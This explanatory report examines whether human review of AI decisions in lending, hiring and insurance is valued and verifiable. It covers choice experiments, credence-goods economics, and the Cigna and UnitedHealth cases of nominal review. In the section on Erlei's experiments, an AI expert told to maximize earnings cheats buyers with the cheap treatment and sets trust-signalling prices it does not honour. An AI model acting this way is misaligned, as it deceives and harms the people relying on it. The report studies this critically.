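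In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) ran a choice experiment to separate the wish for an appeal from the wish to correct errors. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. They randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and what a rejected applicant could do about it.

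| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a person decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides among those left, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A person will look again after a rejection | 15.6 points |
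| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

Applicants therefore valued a human decision about as much as a 20-point cut in wrongful rejections. This is a large effect, but the experiment included no prices.

Applicants valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified people, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points. If applicants wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. Having a person decide didn't become more valuable as errors increased either. Its advantage over AI alone was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 points at the highest.

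This is the best evidence that people could still want a human involved as AI improves, although there are other ways to read it. Applicants may doubt that an appeal would work in a system that makes so many mistakes, or may assume that a system offering appeals is better than its stated error rate. Wang and colleagues also tested no error rate below 10%, which is still very high. Applicants might feel differently about a system that wrongly rejected one qualified person in 500.

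Applicants also placed a high value on having a person involved, even one who might never see their application. When AI screens applicants first, the person chooses only among those it passes. Applicants preferred a system in which a person decides every case by only 3 points, and the gap was no wider when the screening made more mistakes. Like the bank's customers, they seem to have responded more to the human's presence than to what the human could do for them.

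Job applicants aren't the employer's customers, and they put pressure on it mainly by applying elsewhere. On a five-point scale, the respondents rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. An employer could dismiss its human recruiters and still receive many applications from people who disapprove of AI hiring.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on loans that is less encouraging about human review. Yurrita and colleagues found that adding a human supervisor to a hypothetical lending decision didn't change how fair people thought it was. Lyons and colleagues found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type of review and how quickly it happened than about who did it, so a borrower might be satisfied with a quick review by another AI system.

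Even where people insist on being able to appeal to a human, offering appeals costs much less than having a human review every decision. If one in 20 of the invented lender's customers asked for a five-minute review, the lender would spend an average of 25 cents per customer instead of $5. It could satisfy the people who want a person to turn to and still leave 95% of its decisions entirely to AI. A European lender would also struggle to charge extra for a human review on appeal, since EU law already gives borrowers the right to ask for one.

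### Parcels and customer service

A few studies observe what customers actually choose. In *Human or Robot?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analyzed 241,517 deliveries made in 2024 from parcel stations run by the Chinese company Alibaba on 32 university campuses. Customers could collect a parcel themselves or pay for delivery by a human courier or a robot vehicle. Robots made 57% of the deliveries. Price was a key consideration, so this share doesn't reflect only customers' opinions of robots.

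Customers were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose robot delivery for sensitive items such as condoms and lingerie, probably because a robot can't judge them. They also chose robots more often for expensive items, but were slightly more likely to choose a human in bad weather. Customers tended to choose whichever kind of delivery they had used before, and this habit had a much larger effect than the weather.

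Delivering a parcel involves no judgment about the customer, so there is little to appeal, and customers can easily see whether the parcel has arrived. The results for sensitive items are still relevant to lending. A borrower with gambling debts might prefer that no employee read their file, and for that borrower human review would make the product worse. Bambauer and Risch found no such effect overall when they told people that the decision-maker would use private information. They suspect that some people prefer to reveal such things to a machine and others to a person, and that these preferences cancel out.

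According to Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced AI customer service and dismissed hundreds of workers, then found that it needed experts for complicated cases and returned to human workers. This is evidence that AI couldn't handle every request well, but not that customers would pay more for a person. The need for experts could also shrink as AI improves.

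Keeping experts for complicated cases is also a much smaller commitment than providing a person for every customer, and Klarna is still automating routine service. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* reports that on November 17, 2026, the company gave some early users an AI assistant for shopping, bookings and returns.

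## Why buyers cannot tell whether a decision was reviewed

A borrower who is willing to pay for a person to check a loan decision still has to find a lender that does this, and must usually rely on the lender's own claim that it does.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can judge a search good, such as a jacket, by inspecting it before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only after trying it. Phillip Nelson introduced these two categories in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers can't judge even after using them. After a repair, a car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part on the bill.

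In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out that economists now use "credence goods" for two different problems. In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can see whether the result works, as with the car. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't observe whether they got it or whether it did them any good, as with organic food or tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods.

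Human review, like organic food, is a credence good because buyers can't verify it even after purchase. A borrower can't see whether a person opened the file or, if someone did, whether that person read it carefully or just clicked a button. An inspector might find pesticide in an organic farmer's barn, but an employee who skims a file can leave much the same record as one who studies it.

Experience with the lender barely helps a customer tell whether it reviews its decisions. Suppose a customer of the invented lender thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and then somehow learns that the decision on their own loan was right. Reviewed decisions are right 99.8% of the time and unreviewed ones 99.2%, so the customer should now put the chance at 50.2%. Learning that the decision was wrong should cut the estimate to 20%, but wrong decisions are rare, and the people they affect seldom find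 out. Even a refused borrower who repays another lender in full hasn't shown that the refusal was a mistake, because many risky borrowers repay.

Sellers of other credence goods take advantage of what buyers can't see. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the way. These sellers provided too much, but a seller of human review is tempted to provide too little, because the review is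 the expensive part.

### What a doubtful buyer will pay

The invented lender's keenest customers would pay $8 for review if they were sure of getting it. Suppose one of them thinks that a share *q* of the lenders advertising review really do it, and that the label is worth nothing when it is false. The label is then worth 8*q* dollars to that customer. Review costs $5, so an honest lender can cover the cost only if

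8*q* ≥ 5, or *q* ≥ 0.625

The customer must therefore believe that at least five in eight of the lenders using the label are honest. The evidence on creative work makes it quite likely that customers don't value human involvement for its own sake. In that case, the label is worth only 6*q* and the threshold rises to five in six. Customers who would pay no more than $1 wouldn't buy the label even if they trusted every lender using it.

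Doubts about the quality of the review further reduce what customers will pay for the label. Suppose a customer values a real review at $8 and believes that 80% of labeled lenders have someone open the file, but that only three-quarters of those people read it properly. If a careless review is worth nothing, the chance of getting a real one is 60%, and the customer will pay $4.80 for the label.

Nothing so far stops a lender from using the label and skipping the review. The table shows what happens to each kind of lender as cheating spreads and customers come to expect it.

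| Share of labeled lenders that really review | Most a keen customer would pay for the label | Honest lender's gain per decision | Cheating lender's gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.00 | $3.00 | $8.00 |
| 80% | $6.40 | $1.40 | $6.40 |
| 62.5% | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| 50% | $4.00 | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

Cheating earns a lender an extra $5 per decision in every row, so a lender that cares only about profit will cheat no matter how honest its rivals are. The price falls as *q* falls. Once *q* is below 0.625, honest lenders lose money on each review and stop offering reviews, which lowers *q* further. An honest lender can't solve this by cutting its price, because it can't charge less than $5 for long and a cheating lender can match any price. Eventually nobody pays for the label, even though one customer in five would have paid $3 more than a real review costs.

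This could happen slowly. Customers can't catch an individual lender cheating, so *q* falls only when they hear about cheating in general, perhaps from a former employee or a newspaper investigation. Until then they keep paying for reviews that many of them don't get. The spiral also assumes that no lender keeps its word out of conscience.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a similar collapse, using the market for second-hand cars as his example. Sellers know which cars are bad, or "lemons", and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, and the price drops further. Chiu and Karni distinguish this from the problem that Darby and Karni identified, in which a mechanic or doctor both diagnoses the fault or illness and sells the repair or treatment. Akerlof's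 sellers hide a quality that the car already has.

Buyers can't see whether a decision was reviewed, just as the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market can't see whether a car is good. But a car's quality is largely fixed by the time it is sold, while a lender chooses whether to review each decision. It can stop reviewing files when it gets busy and keep the human-review label on its website.

### An expert who can cheat

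Competition doesn't always end this badly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a model of credence goods to work out when self-interest would lead experts to treat buyers honestly. Erlei (2025) tested the model in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, using simple numbers from an earlier experiment by Dulleck and colleagues.

Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 points to the buyer. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 points and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Four experts each post a price for both treatments, in whole points, and four buyers each choose an expert or leave the market with 1.6 points. The chosen expert learns for free which problem the buyer has, then treats the buyer and charges one of the two prices.

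**No rules.** An expert who cares only about money always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, *p*. Buyers can work this out. The cheap treatment solves their problem half the time, so on average they expect to gain

½ × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*

Buyers would get 1.6 by leaving, so they will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole points. The expert earns 3 − 2 = 1, and the buyer gets 2 on average. All the buyers with a big problem pay for a treatment that doesn't work. The eight people earn 12 points between them, half of what they could have earned.

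Under **verifiability**, the buyer can observe which treatment the expert performed, but not whether it was the right one, and the expert can charge only for that treatment. A mechanic, for example, can show that a part was replaced by handing over the old one. The expert can no longer bill for work that didn't happen, but may still choose whichever treatment has the larger profit margin. At prices of 4 and 7, for instance, the cheap treatment yields a profit of 2 and the expensive one 1, so every buyer would get the cheap one. At prices of 3 and 7, both yield 1, so the expert has no reason to cheat and, under the model's assumptions, is honest.

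Buyers can infer these incentives from the prices. When the prices are 3 and 7, they pay 5 on average and always have their problem solved, which leaves them with 5 points. No other pair of prices that gives experts a profit is as good for buyers, so competition should push every expert to charge 3 and 7. The group's total earnings then rise to 24, the maximum possible.

Under liability, the expert has to solve the buyer's problem but may charge either price. The expert will therefore always charge the higher price, so buyers ignore the lower one. Honest treatment costs 4 on average, so competition pushes the higher price down to 5. As before, the buyer keeps 5 points and the total is 24.

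In theory, then, either rule is enough. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that hidden information can't explain cheating by itself, although their result also requires that buyers be alike and stay with the expert who diagnosed them. Chiu and Karni instead model two suppliers with waiting lines, whose customers differ in how much they mind waiting or getting a second opinion. The suppliers have to solve the customer's problem, but every equilibrium still includes some fraud, because they prescribe more work than the customer needs.

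The model fits loan review only loosely. A borrower with a big problem would be one the AI system is wrong about, and the expensive treatment would be a careful review. But the model's expert knows at once who needs the expensive treatment, whereas a reviewer has to read the file to find out, which is most of the cost. Big problems are also much rarer in lending, occurring in 0.8% of the invented lender's decisions, compared with half of the cases in the model. A reviewer who skims every file would therefore nearly always get away with it.

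### What people did under each rule

Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment on credence goods, with 936 students who each played 16 rounds under one of 16 sets of conditions. In the simplest version, the computer matched each buyer with one seller, and sellers could earn 1.6 points by not trading. Without any rules, people traded about half the time, although theory predicted no trade. Liability raised trade to more than 80%. It also raised efficiency, the share of the possible gain that people realized, from below 20% to above 80%.

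Verifiability made no significant difference. Sellers rarely set equal margins, which would have shown buyers that the seller had no reason to cheat. Most set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable. Buyers with a big problem got the cheap treatment 60% of the time, compared with 53% when there were no rules.

Erlei found much the same with adults online. Comprehension questions screened out around 60% of those who started, leaving about 300 Americans to play as experts and about 300 as buyers. They played the game once under each rule, each time with a new group.

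| Rule | Predicted share of the maximum income | Actual share | Buyers who approached an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 61% | 66% |
| Verifiability | 100% | 65% | 66% |
| Liability | 100% | 84% | 78% |

The market without rules did better than predicted because many experts were honest even when it cost them money. Only 15% to 20% of experts' decisions involved overcharging, but roughly 30% of the experts intended to cheat at least one of their four buyers.

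If lenders were as honest as these experts, about 70% of them would always keep their word. That is barely above the 62.5% needed for the label to work when customers value real review at $8, and below the roughly 83% needed when they value it at $6. In the student experiment, only 27% of sellers treated every buyer correctly through all 16 rounds without rules, which is too few at either value. These comparisons are rough, because a lender has shareholders and competitors, and its managers don't make each decision themselves. But they suggest that lenders' honesty alone is a weak basis for a review premium.

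Verifiability failed in both experiments, but for a reason that doesn't apply to human review. Buyers in the game could see which treatment they got, but they didn't know which one they needed. A borrower who pays for review already knows what they want. If a lender could prove that an employee had spent five minutes on the file, the borrower would know that the review happened, but not how carefully the employee read the file, if at all.

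Liability worked much better in the experiments, where buyers could tell if their problem remained. In lending, it is often hard to tell whether a refusal was wrong, and a lender can be liable for a wrong refusal only if somebody can establish that it was wrong. That is a job for courts, licensing bodies and insurers.

Liability may make the label unnecessary where it can work. Suppose the invented lender had to pay $1,000 to every customer it treated wrongly. Review would then save the lender $6 per decision and cost $5, so the lender would review every file, even for customers who would pay only $1 for review. None of them would need to trust a label. But if more than one in six wronged customers never made a successful claim, skipping review would be cheaper again. The lender would also stop using the reviewer if the AI's error rate fell below about 0.67%, assuming the reviewer still caught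 three-quarters of the errors.

### When the expert is an AI

Erlei then gave the experts' job to an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and told it to earn as much as possible for the person it represented. The buyers were still people, and they knew they were dealing with AI. About 200 buyers faced each of three versions of the AI. One had only the instructions for the game, another also had data from 300 simulated markets between AI models, and the third had data from 300 choices by human buyers.

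When no rules stopped experts from cheating, between 44% and 50% of buyers approached an AI expert, compared with the 66% who had approached a human one. When liability required experts to solve the buyer's problem, the difference disappeared, and 77% to 78% approached either kind.

That pattern supports the view that customers want a human reviewer to protect them from bad treatment. If so, a guarantee could serve the same purpose, and a "human reviewed" label would be worth most where no guarantee exists, which is also where a seller can most easily use it falsely.

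The buyers had good reason to be wary, because without liability all three versions of the AI gave every buyer the cheap treatment. With no rules, the AI markets produced 37% or 38% of the maximum income, compared with 61% in the human market. Sellers in the AI markets still earned more than human experts had, which gives real sellers a reason to switch to AI even when it leaves buyers worse off.

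Under verifiability, the AI version with data on human choices set prices of 4 and 8, which gave both treatments the same margin. Buyers seem to have taken this as a sign of honesty, and 67% of them approached the AI, about the same share as had approached human experts. The AI then gave all of them the cheap treatment. It had learned to set prices that win people's trust without providing the honest treatment that usually goes with them. A lender could copy a "human reviewed" label more easily than a pricing strategy, since it only has to print the label.

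Erlei also simulated markets in which AI models played both sides. No AI buyer approached an expert in any simulation without liability, while all of them did with liability. In some of these markets, Erlei told the AI experts to care about fairness or about the two sides' total earnings, and with no rules these experts mostly or always chose honest treatment. They still attracted no customers, because the AI buyers couldn't see the experts' instructions and assumed they would be dishonest. A lender is in the same position if it reviews every file but can't prove it, and it might do especially badly with customers who let an AI agent choose their loan.

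### Showing buyers what the AI aims for

A person can't easily prove that they mean well, but an AI expert has written instructions that a seller could show to buyers. In Erlei's last experiment, human experts could do the work themselves or hand it to the same AI model. Sometimes the AI was set to maximize only the expert's earnings. At other times, experts could choose its objective from four options, including maximizing the total earnings of expert and buyer, equalizing their earnings, and serving only the expert's interests.

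Most experts handed the work to an AI, and more did so when they could choose its objective. A small majority of those who chose one picked an objective that took the buyer into account. Erlei then recruited 610 buyers. All of them could see which experts had used AI, and some could also see the AI's objective.

| AI's objective, with no market rules | Buyers who approached an expert when it was hidden | When it was disclosed |
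|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | 66% | 80% |
| Fixed on the expert's earnings | 70% | 56% |

When experts had chosen the objective, disclosing it also raised the market's income from 52% to 74% of the maximum. The share of buyers choosing a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing one that maximized total earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Fewer buyers chose a human expert who hadn't used AI, but when every AI was self-interested and buyers knew it, the share choosing a human expert rose from 20% to 53%.

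Buyers therefore turned to humans when they knew that the AI would serve the seller's interests, but away from them when they could choose an AI that would serve both sides' interests. This suggests that demand for human review may not last. A lender that could show its AI system was built to get decisions right might win over customers who would otherwise have paid $5 for a reviewer, possibly at very little cost per decision.

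That depends on customers believing the lender. In the experiment the disclosures were always true, because Erlei made them. The experts also didn't know that buyers might see the objective, so they had no reason to choose a generous one to impress them. In an unregulated market, every seller would advertise a generous objective whatever its AI's real instructions, and Erlei expects buyers to disbelieve most such statements. With no rules, experts earned the most, 1.9 points each, when their AI was self-interested and buyers couldn't see its objective. They earned 1.5 when they had chosen the objective and Erlei disclosed it. A statement about an AI's objective would then need its own *q*, just as a statement about human review does.

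The exact percentages may not hold today. The model dates from October 2024, and Erlei chose it because the other models tested had trouble following the game. Current models are far more capable and might set prices differently, and people have had two more years to form opinions about AI. The stakes were also small, with base payments of $1.50 to $3.15 plus a bonus. Buyers may be more careful with a mortgage, but a seller also gains more by cheating on one. Because each group met only once, no expert could gain later from treating a buyer well, whereas a bank may hope to keep a customer for decades.

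### Buyers who see part of the picture

Buyers cannot verify a claim of human review, so a lender that reviews nothing can make the same announcement as the best lender in the market. This prevents good sellers from setting themselves apart by disclosing their quality. In theory, the best seller discloses first, buyers assume that the silent sellers are worse, and the second-best seller then discloses too, until only the worst stays silent. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, explain that this works only when buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing, and that real sellers often publicize good news and withhold the rest.

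Their experiment tested how much true but incomplete information helps. Participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were lemons. A system's quality depended on its accuracy score and on the quality of its data, which determined how well it would handle new cases. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only accuracy, and a final group, which faced the most lemons, saw both.

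Participants who saw neither score used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and ten rounds of experience improved this only slightly. Seeing the accuracy score helped people avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling in their number, though it helped less when lemons dominated the market. It did not change how often people chose to use AI.

A "human reviewed" label is the same kind of partial information, since customers learn that somebody looked at the decision but not how carefully. If the label were reliably true, it could still help customers who already want review to find a lender that provides it. The experiment gives less reason to expect that the label would persuade other customers to start paying for review. The accuracy scores in the experiment were always genuine, so it provides no evidence that a label that is often false would help.

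Complete information also had a limit. Participants who saw both scores avoided the lemons, and the systems they used were right 90% of the time. Yet these participants handed over only about 58% of their decisions and performed around 20% worse than if they had handed over all of them. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason. Even if every customer believed the invented lender's published error rates with and without review, many who stood to gain $6 might still not pay the $5.

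## When a human review is real and when it is nominal

Whether a lender's human review is real or nominal depends on what the employee can do after opening a file. A lender can have an employee open every file and still be selling only nominal review.

### Four conditions for an effective review

A reviewer can reliably correct bad decisions only with all four of these:

- time to read the facts that the decision depends on
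- information beyond the AI system's conclusion, including facts that the system never had
- the competence to reach the decision without the system
- authority to overrule the system without penalty

This list adds time to Baum and Laux's requirements because the seller pays for the reviewer's time. If any one condition fails, the others help little. For example, a senior loan officer with the whole file and full authority can't review much of it in four seconds.

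An employer can plant errors to test whether a review works. The lender takes 100 past files whose right answers it knows, attaches a wrong proposal to each, and mixes them into a reviewer's ordinary work over several months. If the reviewer catches 75, the catch rate is 75%, give or take about 8 percentage points. The lender can't easily measure this rate from ordinary work, because 1,000 of its files contain only about eight errors and it doesn't know which ones they are.

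The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Almost anyone would notice an applicant's age listed as 190, and a test full of such errors would make a careless reviewer look good. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error, so the lender also needs to check how often the reviewer overturns correct proposals.

### Why the override rate misleads

Firms already know how often their reviewers overrule the AI system, so this override rate is a tempting substitute for a test. But it mixes up the quality of the AI with the quality of the reviewer. In these three invented cases, the reviewer overrules the AI equally often:

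| AI system and reviewer | AI's error rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Override rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, attentive reviewer | 0.8% | 75% | None | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewer | 6% | 10% | None | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Good AI, erratic reviewer | 0.8% | None | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

A regulator who saw only the override rate couldn't tell these firms apart, though the second leaves 27 times as many errors as the first. A high override rate is no better as evidence of real review, since the German bankers departed from the AI's recommendation 30% of the time without measurably improving the advice.

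### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews with a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags pairs that aren't on a list of approved combinations. PXDX is far simpler than a modern AI model, but with both, there is a question of whether the person who signs has really reviewed the decision.

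According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna had a financial reason to work this way. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the usual way, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. For small claims it was cheaper to pay. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna warned of "a negative customer experience" in its own presentation but went ahead.

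The doctors were presumably competent to judge these claims, but they had almost no time to do so, and former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews came after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in a lawsuit brought by Cigna members, the company says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and could rely on policies that already reflected the medical evidence.

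That defense is partly right. If two codes are enough to decide a claim under a sound policy, a doctor needs very little time to confirm the result. But the doctor then adds very little, and a patient would be wrong to take the signature on the letter as a sign of medical judgment.

The case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, shows what the codes can miss. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, although it had confirmed the deficiency his own doctor suspected. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor, in a slower review, upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after the test.

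The members accuse Cigna's doctors of "rubber-stamping". A federal court in California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but allowed some of them to argue that Cigna breached its duty to members and broke the state's unfair-competition law. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that August. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask on October 29 to represent all affected members, and the schedule sets a trial for November 30, 2027.

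### UnitedHealth's written promise

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, comes even closer to a dispute over a "human reviewed" label. It concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need nursing-facility care after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

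His estate and other members allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs pursue the claim that the company broke this written promise.

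UnitedHealth says its doctors don't rely on the nH Predict tool when they deny coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process with two kinds of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. When they can't tell whether Medicare's rules cover a patient, they pass the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed doctors with eight to twelve weeks of training in the work. The company says that only these doctors deny coverage and that they consider each patient individually. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review a stay, though they set the dates themselves.

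If this account is accurate, the doctors have the competence and information that a real review requires, but authority is in doubt. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projected length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. Even if the target applied only to averages, a coordinator who kept approving longer stays would have had reason to worry. That pressure could affect patients even if a doctor makes every denial, because coordinators help decide which cases reach the doctors and when.

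More evidence on this may come out. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but stricter doctors could also have caused it.

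As Potter explains, the 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict is the plaintiffs' figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and they say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The insurer may also have wrongly refused many of the other 9,980 patients, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be applied to everyone.

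The plaintiffs also want damages for what they call a "price premium". In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid for a promised claims review that they didn't get, and wouldn't have paid as much if they had known. To win on this theory, they will probably need an expert to estimate how much of an insurance premium was for human review. According to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), UnitedHealth won permission on September 1 to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops customers from claiming damages over prices filed with a regulator. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified a class.

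### Automation bias

A reviewer with time, information, competence and authority may still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. This can get worse as the AI improves. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI system too much screened résumés less well. They also cite Bauer and colleagues (2023), who found that people could follow AI predictions too closely and that explanations could make this worse.

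A chatbot's errors can also mislead doctors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only correct suggestions. All 44 had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the suggestions.

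The experiment doesn't show how the doctors would have done without AI, so part of the gap may come from good suggestions helping the second group. Errors were also far more common than in most real work. The invented lender's AI makes one mistake in every 125 files, so a reviewer who spends five minutes on each file would typically work for more than ten hours between errors. People probably wouldn't stay more alert under those conditions than in a short test full of mistakes.

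Working with AI may also erode the skills that reviewers need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

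Firms can limit automation bias by having reviewers reach their own decision before they see the AI's, as the German bankers did. But this takes about as long as deciding without AI, so it removes most of the saving that led the firm to automate.

### When the AI alone is better

Well before the current generation of AI, critics argued that human oversight often fails. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty systems look safe. Green wanted agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

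Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was more accurate. The experiments used AI systems that are now old, but if the pattern still holds, adding a person will make the result worse on more and more tasks as AI improves.

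The savings-bank experiment, published since, was less discouraging, because the bankers did not measurably worsen the AI's advice. A reviewer can also help by knowing something that isn't in the file, such as that an applicant's employer closed last week. The AI would lack that fact however accurate it was on past data.

Still, the AI will be more accurate alone on some decisions, and human review will make those decisions slightly worse. A customer who pays for the review may get some comfort from it, but would probably be annoyed to learn that it had made a correct decision less likely.

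A defender of human involvement can reply that people also want a way to appeal, an explanation and somebody who takes responsibility. An appeal can improve accuracy even when reviewing every case would reduce it, because people who appeal are more likely to have a real complaint. If 30% of the appealed decisions were wrong, a reviewer who caught three-quarters of errors and overturned one in 500 correct decisions would prevent about 22 errors in every 100 appeals.

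However, appeals help only the people who make them, so a right to appeal is a poor substitute for getting the decision right the first time. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial, and former employees said the company knew that many would rather pay the bill. Potter reports that private Medicare plans together denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

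An explanation helps a customer decide whether to appeal, but only if it gives the actual reason for the decision. Software can also write explanations. Responsibility is harder to automate, because a professional who signs a decision can have a license to lose, which gives the customer something that an accurate system doesn't. Explanation, appeal and responsibility all have value, but a firm can provide them without having anyone read every file beforehand, so they are a better reason for the firm to keep some people than for a customer to buy a reviewed decision.

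### The drift towards nominal review

A seller can end up selling nominal review without lying. Suppose the invented lender charges its keenest customers $8 for a reviewed decision, and its reviewers cost $1 a minute. The catch rates below are also invented.

| Time per file | Cost of review | Lender's margin at $8 | Errors caught | Value to the customer of errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
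| 5 minutes | $5.00 | $3.00 | 75% | $6.00 |
| 1 minute | $1.00 | $7.00 | 30% | $2.40 |
| 1.2 seconds | $0.02 | $7.98 | None | $0 |

The lender can say "a person reviews every decision" in all three rows. Its customers pay for the label and can't see the corrections, so whatever the lender saves by shortening the review is profit. A lender that spends five minutes on each review earns less than half as much per decision as one that spends one minute.

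A real review can become nominal even if nobody intends it. A manager notices that reviewers change only six decisions in 1,000, concludes that they have time to spare, and gives them more files. The reviewers then catch fewer errors, so the override rate falls further, and the manager takes this as proof that the AI is improving. Reviewers also have an incentive to agree with the AI, because agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing may mean writing a justification and missing a speed target.

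Insurers have a stronger incentive than lenders to let this happen, because a correction often costs them money directly. Each time a reviewer overturned one of the denied nerve-test claims, Cigna would have had to pay for the test.

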